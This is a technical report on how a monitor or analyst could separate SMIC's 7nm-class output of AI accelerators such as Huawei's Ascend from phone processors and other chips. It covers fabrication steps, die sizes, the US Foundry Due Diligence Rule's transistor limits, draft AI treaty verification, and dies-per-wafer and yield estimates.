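# Separating AI accelerator output from smartphone and other logic on shared 7nm production lines

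## How one production line makes both phone processors and AI accelerators

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest contract chipmaker, meaning it manufactures chips that other companies design. Its two most advanced processes in volume production, N+2 and N+3, both belong to the 7nm class. The term "7nm" names a generation of chipmaking and no longer refers to the length of anything on the chip. SMIC uses these processes to make both the Kirin processors in Huawei's phones and AI accelerators such as Huawei's Ascend series, which are chips built mainly to run the matrix arithmetic of AI models in data centres.

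Phone processors and AI accelerators start as the same blank silicon wafers and pass through the same machines. The number of wafers SMIC processes in a month is therefore a poor guide to how much AI hardware it produces. Estimating that also requires attribution, which means assigning a share of the output of a fab (a chip factory) to AI accelerators.

### From blank silicon to a finished chip

A fab buys its silicon as polished wafers 300 mm across. Its wafer starts are the number of blank wafers that enter production in a period, usually a month. Wafers travel through the fab in sealed carriers, in batches of up to 25 called lots. A lot normally carries one product.

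The fab then repeats a cycle of steps dozens of times. One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer. Another coats the film with a light-sensitive layer, and a lithography machine shines ultraviolet light onto the coating through a patterned plate called a mask. A developer washes away part of the coating, and an etching machine removes the film that the coating no longer covers. Other machines implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, fill trenches with metal, polish the surface flat and measure the result. The early cycles build transistors, the later ones build layers of wiring above them, and the whole process takes months.

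A lithography machine prints a wafer one exposure field at a time, shifting the wafer between exposures. A field measures at most about 26 by 33 mm and holds one large chip or several small ones. Every printed layer needs at least one mask of its own, and the full series of masks for one chip design is its mask set.

SMIC has extra work at this stage because export controls deny it the extreme-ultraviolet machines that its foreign rivals use for the finest patterns. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, cut open a Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro phones, and found that its finest wiring repeats every 32.5 nm. A single exposure with SMIC's older deep-ultraviolet light can't print lines spaced more closely than roughly 80 nm. The fab therefore prints a coarse set of lines, grows a thin film on both sides of each one, and removes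 the original lines, leaving twice as many sidewalls. Doing this twice gives four lines for every one printed. For the transistors' fins, Ahmad and Wagner infer a starting pattern spaced at 128 nm, which two rounds of doubling reduce to 32 nm. These steps are part of the N+3 process, so an accelerator made on it needs them as much as a phone chip does.

Once the last wiring layer is on, the wafer carries a grid of dies, the pieces of patterned silicon that a saw will later cut apart. Before cutting, every die goes through wafer sort, an electrical test in which fine needles touch its contact pads. The yield is the share of dies that work well enough to sell. It depends mostly on die size and defect density, the average number of defects per square centimetre of wafer that make a die fail. The good dies go on to packaging or into a die bank, a stock that the chip's owner keeps for later.

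Packaging gives the die its external connections and combines it with memory, and the two products differ visibly at this stage. Ahmad and Wagner found the Kirin 9030's memory stacked above the processor in an ordinary phone package. Most accelerators sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a finely wired base called an interposer, an arrangement known as 2.5D packaging. A newer technique, hybrid bonding, joins two pieces of silicon face to face through direct copper contacts, and Huawei plans to use it in later chips.

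### Why the tools accept any design

A fab's process fixes the materials, the film thicknesses and the smallest spacings that the machines can reliably produce, but not what the chip does. SMIC gives its customers design rules and a process design kit, a set of files that lets design software predict how circuits will behave on that process. A design that obeys the rules can go onto the line. In lithography, changing the product means mounting a different mask set on the same machine and loading the matching settings.

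The likeness extends to standard cells, the small ready-made blocks of transistors from which engineers compose most of a chip's logic. These cells all have the same height and sit in rows. Ahmad and Wagner measured a cell height of 228 nm on N+3, against 252 nm on N+2, and found the same 228 nm in all three types of processor core on the Kirin 9030. They found only one cell library on the chip, whereas the comparable process from TSMC, the Taiwanese industry leader, has two in wide use. They attribute this to SMIC's smaller customer base and the constraints on Chinese design software. If other customers use the same single library, accelerator logic and phone logic will look much alike under a microscope. One chip is weak evidence that they do, since SMIC may offer cells that Huawei's phone designers didn't need.

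Products made on the same process can differ in some layers. The process largely determines the lowest wiring layers, but the number and spacing of the higher ones vary with the design. Ahmad and Wagner note that even two phone processors on the same process can differ widely in these higher layers. Two products can therefore share every machine in the factory and still go through somewhat different sequences of steps.

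### Who uses the lines

The evidence is best for phones, because anybody can buy one and take it apart. Huawei's chip design arm, HiSilicon, returned to the market in late 2023 with the Kirin 9000s, made on N+2. The Kirin 9010 and 9020 followed on the same process. Two laboratories agree that the Kirin 9030 uses N+3. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process in December 2025, and Ahmad and Wagner published their own measurements six months later.

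The public evidence for accelerators relies more on unnamed sources and analysts' estimates. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* places the newest Ascends on N+3 together with the Kirin 9030, and the research organisation Epoch AI also places the compute dies of the current Ascend 950 and the coming Ascend 960 on N+3. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights accepts that N+3 can make a good phone processor but judges it unviable for data-centre chips, whose larger dies would yield too poorly. TechInsights had examined a phone chip and was forecasting the economics of data-centre chips, and Huawei has since continued to sell the Ascend 950. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, the AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of one version in a single data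 centre. TechInsights may still be right that yields are poor, but that would affect how many wafers the Ascends use, not whether they share the line.

Huawei shares SMIC's N+2 process with other chip designers. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) names seven that rely on it for their high-end products, including Huawei's own HiSilicon and Cambricon, whose Siyuan 590 accelerator reportedly entered volume production in the third quarter of 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* describes phone processors, Ascends and Cambricon's chips as competing for the same family of wafers, so SMIC must rebalance its commitments to other customers when it gives one customer more. Liang and Li's *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* put the number of competitors at fifteen by July 2026.

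| Designer | Product | Class | Reported process | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (HiSilicon) | Kirin 9000s, 9010, 9020 | Phone processor | N+2 | Ahmad and Wagner |
| Huawei (HiSilicon) | Kirin 9030 | Phone processor | N+3 | Ahmad and Wagner; TechInsights |
| Huawei (HiSilicon) | Ascend 950; Ascend 960 (due 2027) | AI accelerator | N+3 | Epoch AI |
| Cambricon | Siyuan 590 and 690 | AI accelerator | N+2 | Tom's Hardware |
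| Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, T-Head (Alibaba), Kunlunxin (Baidu) | High-end AI chips | AI accelerator | N+2 | TrendForce |

HiSilicon also designs Kunpeng server processors and chips for network switches and routers, and Huawei sells PCs with its own processors. Any of these chips designed for the N+2 or N+3 process uses wafers from the same pool. They complicate attribution more than phone chips do, because server processors are also used in data centres but are not AI accelerators.

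Two people told Nikkei Asia that China's central and local governments help determine which designers receive capacity, so ordinary bargaining between a foundry and its customers does not settle the split. Huawei gets the most support, followed by Cambricon, T-Head, the server maker Sugon, and then smaller developers such as Moore Threads and MetaX. Only this ranking is public, not the amount each company receives. Even a full breakdown by company would not show how Huawei, the largest customer, divides its wafers between phone processors and AI accelerators.

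A second site may soon make 7nm-class chips. Huali Microelectronics, a subsidiary of China's second-largest contract chipmaker, Hua Hong, is preparing a 7nm-class line in Shanghai with Huawei's help, according to a Reuters report summarised in The Decoder's *Hua Hong becomes the second Chinese chipmaker to crack 7nm manufacturing*. Biren is already using the line for prototypes. CNews' *Китайский гигант микроэлектроники запускает выпуск ИИ-чипов на новом техпроцессе*, a longer Russian account of the same report, places the work at Hua Hong's Fab 6, which until now has made 22nm and 28nm chips, and gives a target of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Reuters could not establish the yield. The word "crack" in The Decoder's headline overstates the progress of a line still at the prototype stage. In August 2026, Reuters still called SMIC the only Chinese foundry able to mass-produce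 7nm logic, in a report carried as The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand*.

Ahmad and Wagner write that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong because the government wants it to. If Hua Hong's Huali line follows SMIC's design rules closely, a customer could in principle move a design from one company's fab to the other's, and a monitor who watched only SMIC would lose track of the accelerator wafers.

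### Why the split matters

Suppose two fabs each start 30,000 wafers a month on the same process, but one uses a fifth of them for accelerators and the other uses four fifths. With the same accelerator design and yield, the second fab makes four times as much AI hardware, even though both start the same number of wafers. Published estimates are consistent with differences of this kind. In a 2025 forecast, SemiAnalysis expected roughly 45,000 advanced wafers a month from SMIC by the end of that year, with Ascend production needing at most 20,000 of them, which leaves more than half for other chips.

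The uncertainty is a nuisance for investors and trade officials, but it would be a basic problem for an international agreement to limit AI, and people have begun to draft such agreements. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AI far smarter than humans, built with anything like present methods, would lead to human extinction. Its companion website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would ban large AI training runs and put sizeable clusters of AI chips under international supervision. The draft is meant as an illustration, and its drafters say they are not policymakers or experts in international law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a later, fuller version from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under it,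 member states would locate existing AI chips, track new ones as factories produce them, and monitor how the owners use them.

Both drafts count computing power in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 accelerator. Under *Article II* of the treaty draft, a chip's total processing performance (TPP) is twice the number of multiply-accumulate operations it can do per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. Each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so an H100, at 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, scores 990 × 16 = 15,840. Epoch AI lists the Ascend 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory, at 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 8,000, about half the H100's.

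The draft treaty would supervise clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, a threshold that 32 of these Ascends would exceed. Each Ascend contains two compute dies, and one 300 mm wafer has room for more than the 64 dies needed, before accounting for defects. With tens of thousands of wafer starts a month, even a small error in attribution would hide enough chips to exceed that threshold many times over. An annual cap on new accelerators would have the same problem, because checking it requires knowing how many were made. A complete ban on new AI chips would not solve the problem either. The notes to the draft's Article VI, which covers chip production, discuss such a ban as a fallback and concede that someone would still have to monitor the fabs to make sure they made only other kinds of chip.

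The agreement's definition of an AI chip also matters. Article II covers circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", lists neural processing units (NPUs) among them, and leaves a more precise definition to an annex. The Kirin 9030 has an NPU on the die, with three cores that speed up AI tasks on the phone. The chip as a whole is ordinarily considered a phone processor, so the definition has to rely on the word "primarily" to exclude it. The same article adds that hardware designed for other uses may count if it can be effectively repurposed for AI.

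### The Article VI claim and two kinds of monitor

The notes to Article VI acknowledge that some of the processes used to make AI chips also produce smartphone chips, but state that the chips themselves are "easily differentiated". According to the notes, present AI chips would be identifiable by their large HBM capacity and specialised matrix-multiply components, among other factors, though the drafters expect designs to change. The notes conclude that, because the chips can be told apart, monitoring AI chip production would have relatively small effects on the rest of the chip industry.

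SMIC is a hard test of the claim. The supply chain in the notes runs through Nvidia, TSMC and extreme-ultraviolet lithography, with two or three plants at its centre. SMIC makes accelerators without extreme-ultraviolet machines, on lines that also serve China's largest phone designer. The claim also leaves open who is telling the chips apart, and at what stage of production. The answer could well be different for a finished accelerator on a bench and a half-built wafer in a sealed carrier.

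This report treats two kinds of monitor separately. The outside analyst works from public or purchased evidence: company accounts, news reports, satellite pictures, and phones and accelerators bought for dissection. SMIC's disclosures give this analyst little help. An executive-level source told Nikkei Asia that the company does not explicitly describe any of its facilities as "advanced", and its quarterly reports give capacity in 8-inch equivalents, a unit that combines old and new processes. SMIC's comments about AI can also mislead an analyst into reading its growth as accelerator output. Its co-chief executive credited AI for the record second quarter of 2026, but most of the rise in shipments came from chips other than CPUs and GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* lists power-management parts and components for optical transceivers among them.

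No agreement for inspecting chip fabs exists yet, so inspectors' powers would have to be designed. The treaty draft would set up an International Superintelligence Agency with a division for chip tracking and manufacturing safeguards. A majority of the agency's 15-member Executive Council could approve a challenge inspection, which is a non-routine visit prompted by suspicion. Scher and colleagues would also have the United States and China run their own verification efforts in parallel. Their proposal bars inspectors from removing storage devices or data from training facilities, and SMIC would probably demand at least as much protection for its process recipes and its customers' mask designs.

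## What die size and transistor count reveal

Before a monitor can assign wafers to AI accelerators, someone has to decide which chips count as accelerators. Any sensible definition includes the Ascend 950. The definition matters for chips that do some AI work without being accelerators, such as phone processors with AI blocks and the chips that run neural networks in cars and cameras. It also matters for chips that resemble accelerators from the outside, such as the main processors and network switches in a data centre, which can be as large as the accelerators beside them.

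### Function, performance and size

The ordinary definition of an AI accelerator, like the draft treaty's, depends on what the designers mainly built the chip to do. This handles most hard cases sensibly. It excludes phone processors, even those with an NPU, as well as switch chips, which move packets of data, and server processors, which run general software. But a chip's main purpose is hard to verify, because it isn't marked on the silicon and a customer who wants to hide accelerators will describe them as something else.

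US export controls rely mainly on computing performance, which is easier to state exactly. The thresholds appear in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Its entry 3A090.a covers any chip with a TPP (the score that the draft treaty also uses) of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is the TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. The Ascend 950 has a TPP of 8,000 on roughly 800 mm² of compute silicon, a density of about 10, so it meets both conditions. A phone NPU that performs 50 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of only 400.

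Chips for cars and for "edge" devices, which run AI models locally instead of in a data centre, are harder to classify. Suppose a car chip performs 300 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a 350 mm² die. Its TPP of 2,400 and density of 6.9 would bring it within the entry, but a note exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". The same die is therefore exempt in a car but controlled in a server card. A monitor in the fab would see the same design on the same kind of wafer in both cases, and would have to ask about its intended use.

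Performance figures also arrive late, because the rule uses the highest value the manufacturer claims for a chip, and an unfinished wafer has no datasheet yet. A designer can also lower a chip's rating without changing the silicon, by slowing its clock or switching off some of its circuits. Even the fab may not know what a design can do. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, contracts can forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. The bureau therefore turned to the process used to make the chip and the number of transistors in the finished package, both of which manufacturers can check themselves.

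Its limit of 30 billion transistors per package gives a size test to set beside the other two.

| Chip | By function | By performance (3A090.a) | By size (30 billion transistors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | Accelerator | Accelerator | Accelerator |
| Phone processor with an NPU | Not an accelerator | Not an accelerator | Not an accelerator at present |
| Car chip | Not an accelerator, though it does the same arithmetic | Depends on speed and marketing | Depends on the design |
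| Small edge AI chip | Not an accelerator | Usually not an accelerator | Not an accelerator |
| Large server processor | Not an accelerator | Usually not an accelerator | Often flagged |
| Large network switch chip | Not an accelerator | Not an accelerator | Often flagged |

The size test misclassifies the chips in the last two rows and is unreliable for car chips, but a monitor can apply it to a wafer without knowing what the chip does. It makes sense to keep function as the definition and use size to find the chips that need a closer look.

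### How large the dies are

Phone processors and accelerators are far enough apart in size that rough measurements are good enough to separate them.

| Chip | Logic dies in the package | Area of each die | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000s | 1 | 107 mm² | TechInsights |
| Ascend 910B | 1 | about 665 mm² | Epoch AI, from the 910C, which uses two dies of the same design |
| Ascend 910C | 2 | about 665 mm² | Epoch AI |
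| Ascend 950 (PR and DT versions) | 2 compute dies | about 400 mm² | Epoch AI |

The Ascend 910C's die has more than six times the area of the Kirin 9000s's, while the Ascend 950's has less than four times. Epoch AI thinks the 950's die was probably made smaller to improve yield. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's logic dies, but the 950 depends much more heavily on SMIC, whose process is less mature. On such a process, two 400 mm² dies lose less silicon to defects than two 665 mm² dies.

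The 950's smaller compute dies make a monitor's work harder, although phone chips are still easy to tell apart. Few products other than accelerators justify a 665 mm² die on a 7nm-class process, but a 400 mm² die could also be a server processor, a switch chip or one of the larger car chips. The arrangement of dies on the wafer is also less distinctive. An exposure field covers at most 858 mm², so it holds only one die of the 910C's size but can fit two of the 950's compute dies if their shape allows.

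A die size of 400 mm² is also not a permanent signature. Huawei's published plans call for the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to have four times the performance of the 950. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to raise transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the gain would have to come from larger dies, more dies per package, or both. A monitor looking for a specific die size would need to update it with every generation.

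### A size test already in law

The US rule of January 2025, usually called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, is the best working example of a size test. It grew out of a foundry's failure to recognise accelerators, which the House Select Committee on China (2026) recounts in a letter to the Commerce Department. TSMC made roughly $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, a Chinese design company that ordered them as if for its own products. In October 2024, TechInsights found a TSMC-made compute die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, years after the United States had barred such sales to Huawei. The committee says Huawei obtained millions of dies this way.

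TSMC must have known the size of Sophgo's dies, because a foundry always knows the area of the dies it prints, but it had no strict rule about what to conclude from that size. US guidance from October 2023 treated a product as suspicious if it combined more than 50 billion transistors with HBM. The Bureau of Industry and Security later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could exceed its performance thresholds. It also recognized that a customer could order a die just under the limit and have another company package it into something more powerful.

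The 2025 rule reverses the burden of proof. It applies to logic chips made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors, a group that takes in the finned transistors of all 7nm-class chips. A foundry or packaging company that wants to export such a chip must presume that it falls under 3A090.a and that somebody designed or marketed it for data centres. Unless the company can overcome the presumption, it needs a licence to send the chip anywhere in the world. As written in January 2025, the rule offers three ways out:

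- An approved or authorised chip designer supplies a datasheet or other statement showing that the chip is below the performance thresholds. The rule named 33 approved designers, among them Apple, Nvidia and Qualcomm.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (which include China), and attests to the number of transistors in the finished package.
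- One of 24 approved packaging companies does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

For the second and third routes, the package must contain fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit is higher for packages without HBM, at 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. The text omits 2028, so read literally, the limit for these packages would fall back to 30 billion that year, which is presumably a slip. Another slip is in the paragraph on what companies must presume, which applies the presumption to packages "below" 30 billion transistors, while the bureau's own explanation uses "exceeding". Treaty drafters who borrow the method should check for such errors, since a government that wanted to cheat could exploit them.

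The limit applies to a package's "aggregated approximated transistor count". The company multiplies the area of each advanced logic die in the package by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adds up the results. Memory and dies made on older processes with planar transistors don't count. According to the rule, this method may give a figure well above the true number, because few designs fill a die as densely as the process allows. A package whose estimate is under the limit must therefore have a true count under it too. In borderline cases, the company may instead count the transistors by running standard design software on the chip's layout file.

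Under the US scheme, a customer's statement counts only if the customer is an approved or authorised designer. Foundries must also report every quarter on what they sell to authorised designers, including product names and quantities. A similar list covering all of SMIC's customers would give a monitor most of the information it wants. However, the scheme cannot simply be transferred to SMIC, because it relies on foundries and packagers that have a reason to stay on good terms with Washington. SMIC would itself be under inspection, so an inspector would have to measure the dies or at least verify SMIC's figures.

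### Its standing at the end of 2026

For more than a year the rule's legal position was uncertain. The worldwide licence requirement behind it first appeared in another measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 the US government announced that it would not enforce that measure. The House Select Committee on China warned in August 2026 that a foundry might conclude its own duties had lapsed too, although the committee knew of none that had acted on this reading and said TSMC and others had kept to the rule. In the meantime the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for approved status from 13 April to 31 December 2026.

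The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and kept the presumption, with fewer ways to overcome it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the change affects chips from designers who are neither approved nor authorised, and that the remaining routes depend on where the designer or its parent company is based. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers, who can't qualify as authorised, face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. 이's *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026) describes worries that losing the quick route through approved packagers would hurt South Korea's foundries and packaging firms.

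The official summary of the November rule mentions fewer routes but doesn't mention a new transistor limit. After almost two years, the US government chose to rely less on transistor counts attested by packagers and more on knowing who the designer is. Its stated aim is to oversee companies that use advanced production in third countries, and a foundry can't learn who owns its customer from a transistor count.

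### What the industry objected to

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all of the US chip industry by revenue, asked for several changes to the original rule. A size test at SMIC would raise the same problems that prompted these requests.

One request was to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, on the grounds that they are far below the limit and unlikely to train AI models. Epoch AI puts the density of SMIC's N+3 process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, so 10 billion transistors would fill only about 88 mm². The exemption would cover small chips, but a flagship phone processor would still need checking. The association suggested that the exemption might exclude chips with HBM or an equivalent such as a die-to-die connection. This precaution is sensible because many small dies can be combined into one large chip.

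The association also wanted to exempt multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. If the government insisted on a limit, it proposed 600 bare dies or ten wafers per production run for each customer. Those limits would be too high for an agreement with a low threshold. Six hundred Ascend 950 compute dies are enough for 300 accelerators, which equal about 150 H100s by TPP, while the draft treaty's threshold is 16. A customer could also order another run. Prototype wafers need less paperwork than volume production, but a monitor can't ignore them.

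Another objection concerned "dummy" transistors, which do no computing but help etching and polishing work evenly across the die. The association wanted them left out of the count. Excluding them would make the count a better guide to what a chip can do, but someone would have to study the layout file, which a foundry's customers want to protect. An inspector who relies on die area and process density doesn't need that file.

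The most serious objection was that a foundry may need the packager's attestation before it ships the wafers, when the package doesn't exist yet and the packager can only attest to a plan. An inspector inside SMIC would have the same problem, because the dies there would not yet be packaged.

### Density times area

At N+3's density of 113 million transistors per square millimetre, the 30-billion-transistor limit corresponds to about 265 mm² of logic (30,000 ÷ 113), or a square about 16 mm on each side. The Ascend 950's two compute dies total 800 mm² and about 90 billion transistors, three times the limit. Either die alone, at about 45 billion, would exceed it.

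Phone processors are well below the limit. A die the size of the Kirin 9000s would hold about 12 billion transistors at N+3 density, and the actual chip has fewer because SMIC makes it on the less dense N+2. The Kirin 9030 does use N+3. If its die is 140 mm², some 30% larger than the 9000s, it has about 16 billion transistors. The exact area hardly matters, since the die would have to be almost twice that size to reach the limit.

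Huawei's 2026 Kirin, which stacks circuits in layers, comes closer. Huawei says its density is 55% higher. A 55% increase on N+3's density gives about 175 million transistors per square millimetre.

| Package | Logic area | Density (millions per mm²) | Approximated count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000s-sized die | 107 mm² | 113 | 12 billion |
| Assumed Kirin 9030-sized die | 140 mm² | 113 | 16 billion |
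| Same footprint, 2026 Kirin | 140 mm² | 175 | 25 billion |
| **US limit on N+3** | **265 mm²** | **113** | **30 billion** |
| One Ascend 950 compute die | 400 mm² | 113 | 45 billion |
| Ascend 950 package | 800 mm² | 113 | 90 billion |

At that density, a phone processor with a footprint of 171 mm² would have 30 billion transistors. The shortcut in the US rule could flag an even smaller one. If the two layers were separate N+3 dies of 140 mm² each, the method would count both in full and estimate nearly 32 billion transistors, although the real number would be about 25 billion. Checking the design file would clear the chip, as would the higher limit for packages without HBM in the years when it applies. But a monitor who used a flat limit of 30 billion and measured only die area would start to classify phone processors as accelerators.

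A fixed transistor limit can catch more ordinary chips as density rises. Epoch AI expects SMIC's future N+4 process to reach 137 million transistors per square millimetre, at which density 30 billion transistors would fit into 219 mm². Raising the limit over time, as the US rule does for packages without HBM, keeps ordinary chips below it but also allows larger accelerators to stay below it.

The present limit already leaves some room for advanced AI chips. Suppose Huawei designed a smaller accelerator with the same performance density as the Ascend 950, a TPP of about 10 per square millimetre. At 260 mm², it would have a TPP of 2,600 and just over 29 billion transistors. It would pass the size test, yet it would clearly meet the performance conditions in 3A090.a, whose lower TPP threshold of 1,600 the design would reach at only 160 mm². The Bureau of Industry and Security considered it "very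 unlikely" that a chip below the limit is an advanced AI chip. That may fairly describe what companies were selling in January 2025, when nobody had a reason to design for the limit, but it is less reassuring for a treaty whose members might have one. About 98 of these smaller accelerators would match 16 H100s on paper, and Huawei's main strength is connecting large numbers of weak chips, such as the 384 in its CloudMatrix 384 system.

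### Why the package is the unit to count

If Huawei built the Ascend 950's 800 mm² of logic from four 200 mm² dies instead of two 400 mm² dies, each die would have fewer than 23 billion transistors and fall below a 30-billion-transistor threshold applied to individual dies. If it used eight 100 mm² dies, each would be smaller than a Kirin 9000s. In both cases, the finished product would still contain 90 billion transistors. The US rule covers all three designs because it adds up the transistors across all the dies in a package.

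Huawei might switch to smaller dies with no thought of evasion, because they improve yield, which is probably why it has already gone from 665 mm² to 400 mm². But each die needs space along its edges for connections to its neighbours, data takes longer to travel between dies than within one, and, as Epoch AI notes, a package with more parts has more ways to fail. One bad joint may ruin an expensive package and several good dies. These drawbacks make eight small dies unattractive today, but a government trying to hide accelerators could decide to accept them.

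A count by package can't be completed at the fab. An inspector at SMIC can establish that a wafer holds 200 mm² dies, but the customer may not have decided how many will go into each package, and can postpone that decision for months by keeping unpackaged dies in a die bank. The inspector therefore needs either access to the packaging plant or a declaration of the intended package that someone can check later against finished products.

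Some dies in the package may not belong in the transistor count. A purported picture of the Ascend 950PR, the version now in volume production, seems to show input/output dies on either side of the two compute dies. The US method excludes these dies if a foundry makes them on an older planar process, but counts them in full if they use finned transistors, even though they do no matrix arithmetic. Including them doesn't change which side of the limit the Ascend 950 falls on, but it might for a chip closer to the limit.

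### Reading size from a wafer or a product

A photograph of a wafer with a ruler in it would be enough to measure die size in a fab. Once a wafer has a few patterned layers, the dies show up as a regular grid with narrow lanes between them for the saw. A square die of 400 mm² has sides of 20 mm, so about 15 fit across the middle of a 300 mm wafer, compared with about 29 dies the size of the Kirin 9000s. Dies are often rectangular, so the inspector has to measure in both directions. The result includes the width of the saw lane, which adds a percent or so.

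The wafers travel in sealed carriers, so inspectors could see the die grid only if SMIC opened some of them or handed over images from its own inspection machines. This would still be one of the least intrusive requests an inspector could make, because the grid shows the outline of each die and almost nothing about the circuits inside. SMIC could lower the resolution of the images enough to obscure the circuits while keeping the grid legible.

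Outside analysts have to work from finished products. Phone processors are easy to measure because an analyst can buy the phone, remove the memory stacked above the processor and expose the die. Accelerators are harder to obtain, so analysts sometimes have to rely on photographs, using a feature of known length to set the scale. Area depends on the square of length, so a 5% error in the scale becomes an error of about 10% in area. An Ascend 950 die estimated at 400 mm² might actually measure 360 or 440 mm², which is still far larger than a phone processor. Anyone who obtains one of Cambricon's Siyuan accelerators can measure it in the same way.

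An analyst can examine the die of a purchased chip, but must also establish which foundry made it. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, for example, found logic dies from TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could build about 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026 from its remaining stocks of Samsung memory and from smuggled HBM. If any of these also use stockpiled TSMC dies, multiplying the number of 910Cs by their die area would overstate how many wafers SMIC processed.

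### Large chips that are not accelerators

Die size reliably separates phone processors from today's Ascends, but it doesn't show what a chip does. A server processor and an accelerator, each with two 400 mm² dies on N+3, would have the same grid on the wafer, the same area and, by the US method, the same 90 billion transistors. Huawei designs both kinds of product, so knowing that it is the customer wouldn't show which one is being made.

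Counting every large die as an accelerator can substantially overstate accelerator production. If SMIC started 10,000 wafers a month with large dies, and a quarter of them carried server processors or switch chips, the count of accelerator wafers would be a third too high. The figure would still be a useful upper limit, as long as nobody was building accelerators from small dies.

The notes to the draft treaty's Article VI rely on HBM to tell AI accelerators from server processors of the same size, but that test would probably miss about half of the accelerators Huawei makes this year. The Ascend 950PR probably uses a slower kind of memory, because Chinese makers couldn't supply enough HBM at the start of 2026. Epoch AI expects the 950PR to account for 750,000 of the 1.5 million Ascends Huawei produces this year. Telling these chips from server processors requires looking at the pattern inside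 the die, where an accelerator devotes much of its area to repeated blocks of multipliers and a server processor to general-purpose cores and their caches.

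## From wafers to chips

A monitor who knows which wafers carry accelerator dies still has to work out how many accelerators will come from them, which depends on how many dies fit on a wafer and what share of those dies work (the yield). Outside analysts often do the reverse, using the number of chips a company sells to estimate how many wafers it used. A wrong yield distorts both calculations just as badly.

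### How many dies fit

The usual formula divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die, then subtracts something for the dies that the round edge cuts off. Du, Huang and Zardini (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors*, use this version:

dies per wafer = π(d/2)² / A − πd / √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter in millimetres and A is the die's area in square millimetres. The edge term is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,686 mm² and a circumference of about 942 mm. For a 400 mm² die, whose diagonal is 28.3 mm, the formula gives 176.7 − 33.3, or about 143 dies.

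This count is slightly high because the formula ignores the saw lanes and the narrow rim where a fab can't make good dies. A 3 mm rim would lower it from 143 to 137. The formula also ignores how the dies are laid out. *CATCH* (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025), which presents a cost model for chips built from several dies, notes that an ordinary saw cuts straight across the whole wafer, so the dies have to sit on a regular grid. The model tries different grids to see how many dies fit. An inspector with a photograph of the wafer can count the dies. For an outside analyst, an error of a few percent is minor compared with the uncertainty about yield.

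### How many of them work

The simplest yield formula assumes that fatal defects land on the wafer at random and independently of one another. The average number per die is then the defect density D times the die area A, and the Poisson distribution gives the probability that a die has none:

yield = exp(−D × A)

Defect density is given per square centimetre, so a 400 mm² die counts as 4 cm². The table below assumes 0.2 defects per cm² for all three chips, which is an illustrative value, not a measurement of SMIC's lines.

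| Chip | Die area | Dies per wafer | Average defects per die | Yield | Good dies | Finished chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000s | 107 mm² | 596 | 0.21 | 81% | about 480 | about 480 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 143 | 0.80 | 45% | 64 | 32 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 80 | 1.33 | 26% | 21 | 10 |

The Ascend 950's compute die is less than four times the size of the phone die, but a wafer yields about 7.5 times as many good phone dies as good Ascend dies. Each Ascend 950 needs two compute dies, so a wafer yields about 15 times as many phone processors as accelerators.

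The last column assumes that wafer sort finds the bad dies before packaging and that packaging ruins none of the good ones. If a packager paired the 950's dies without testing them, both dies would work in only 20% of packages, and the wafer would yield about 14 accelerators instead of 32.

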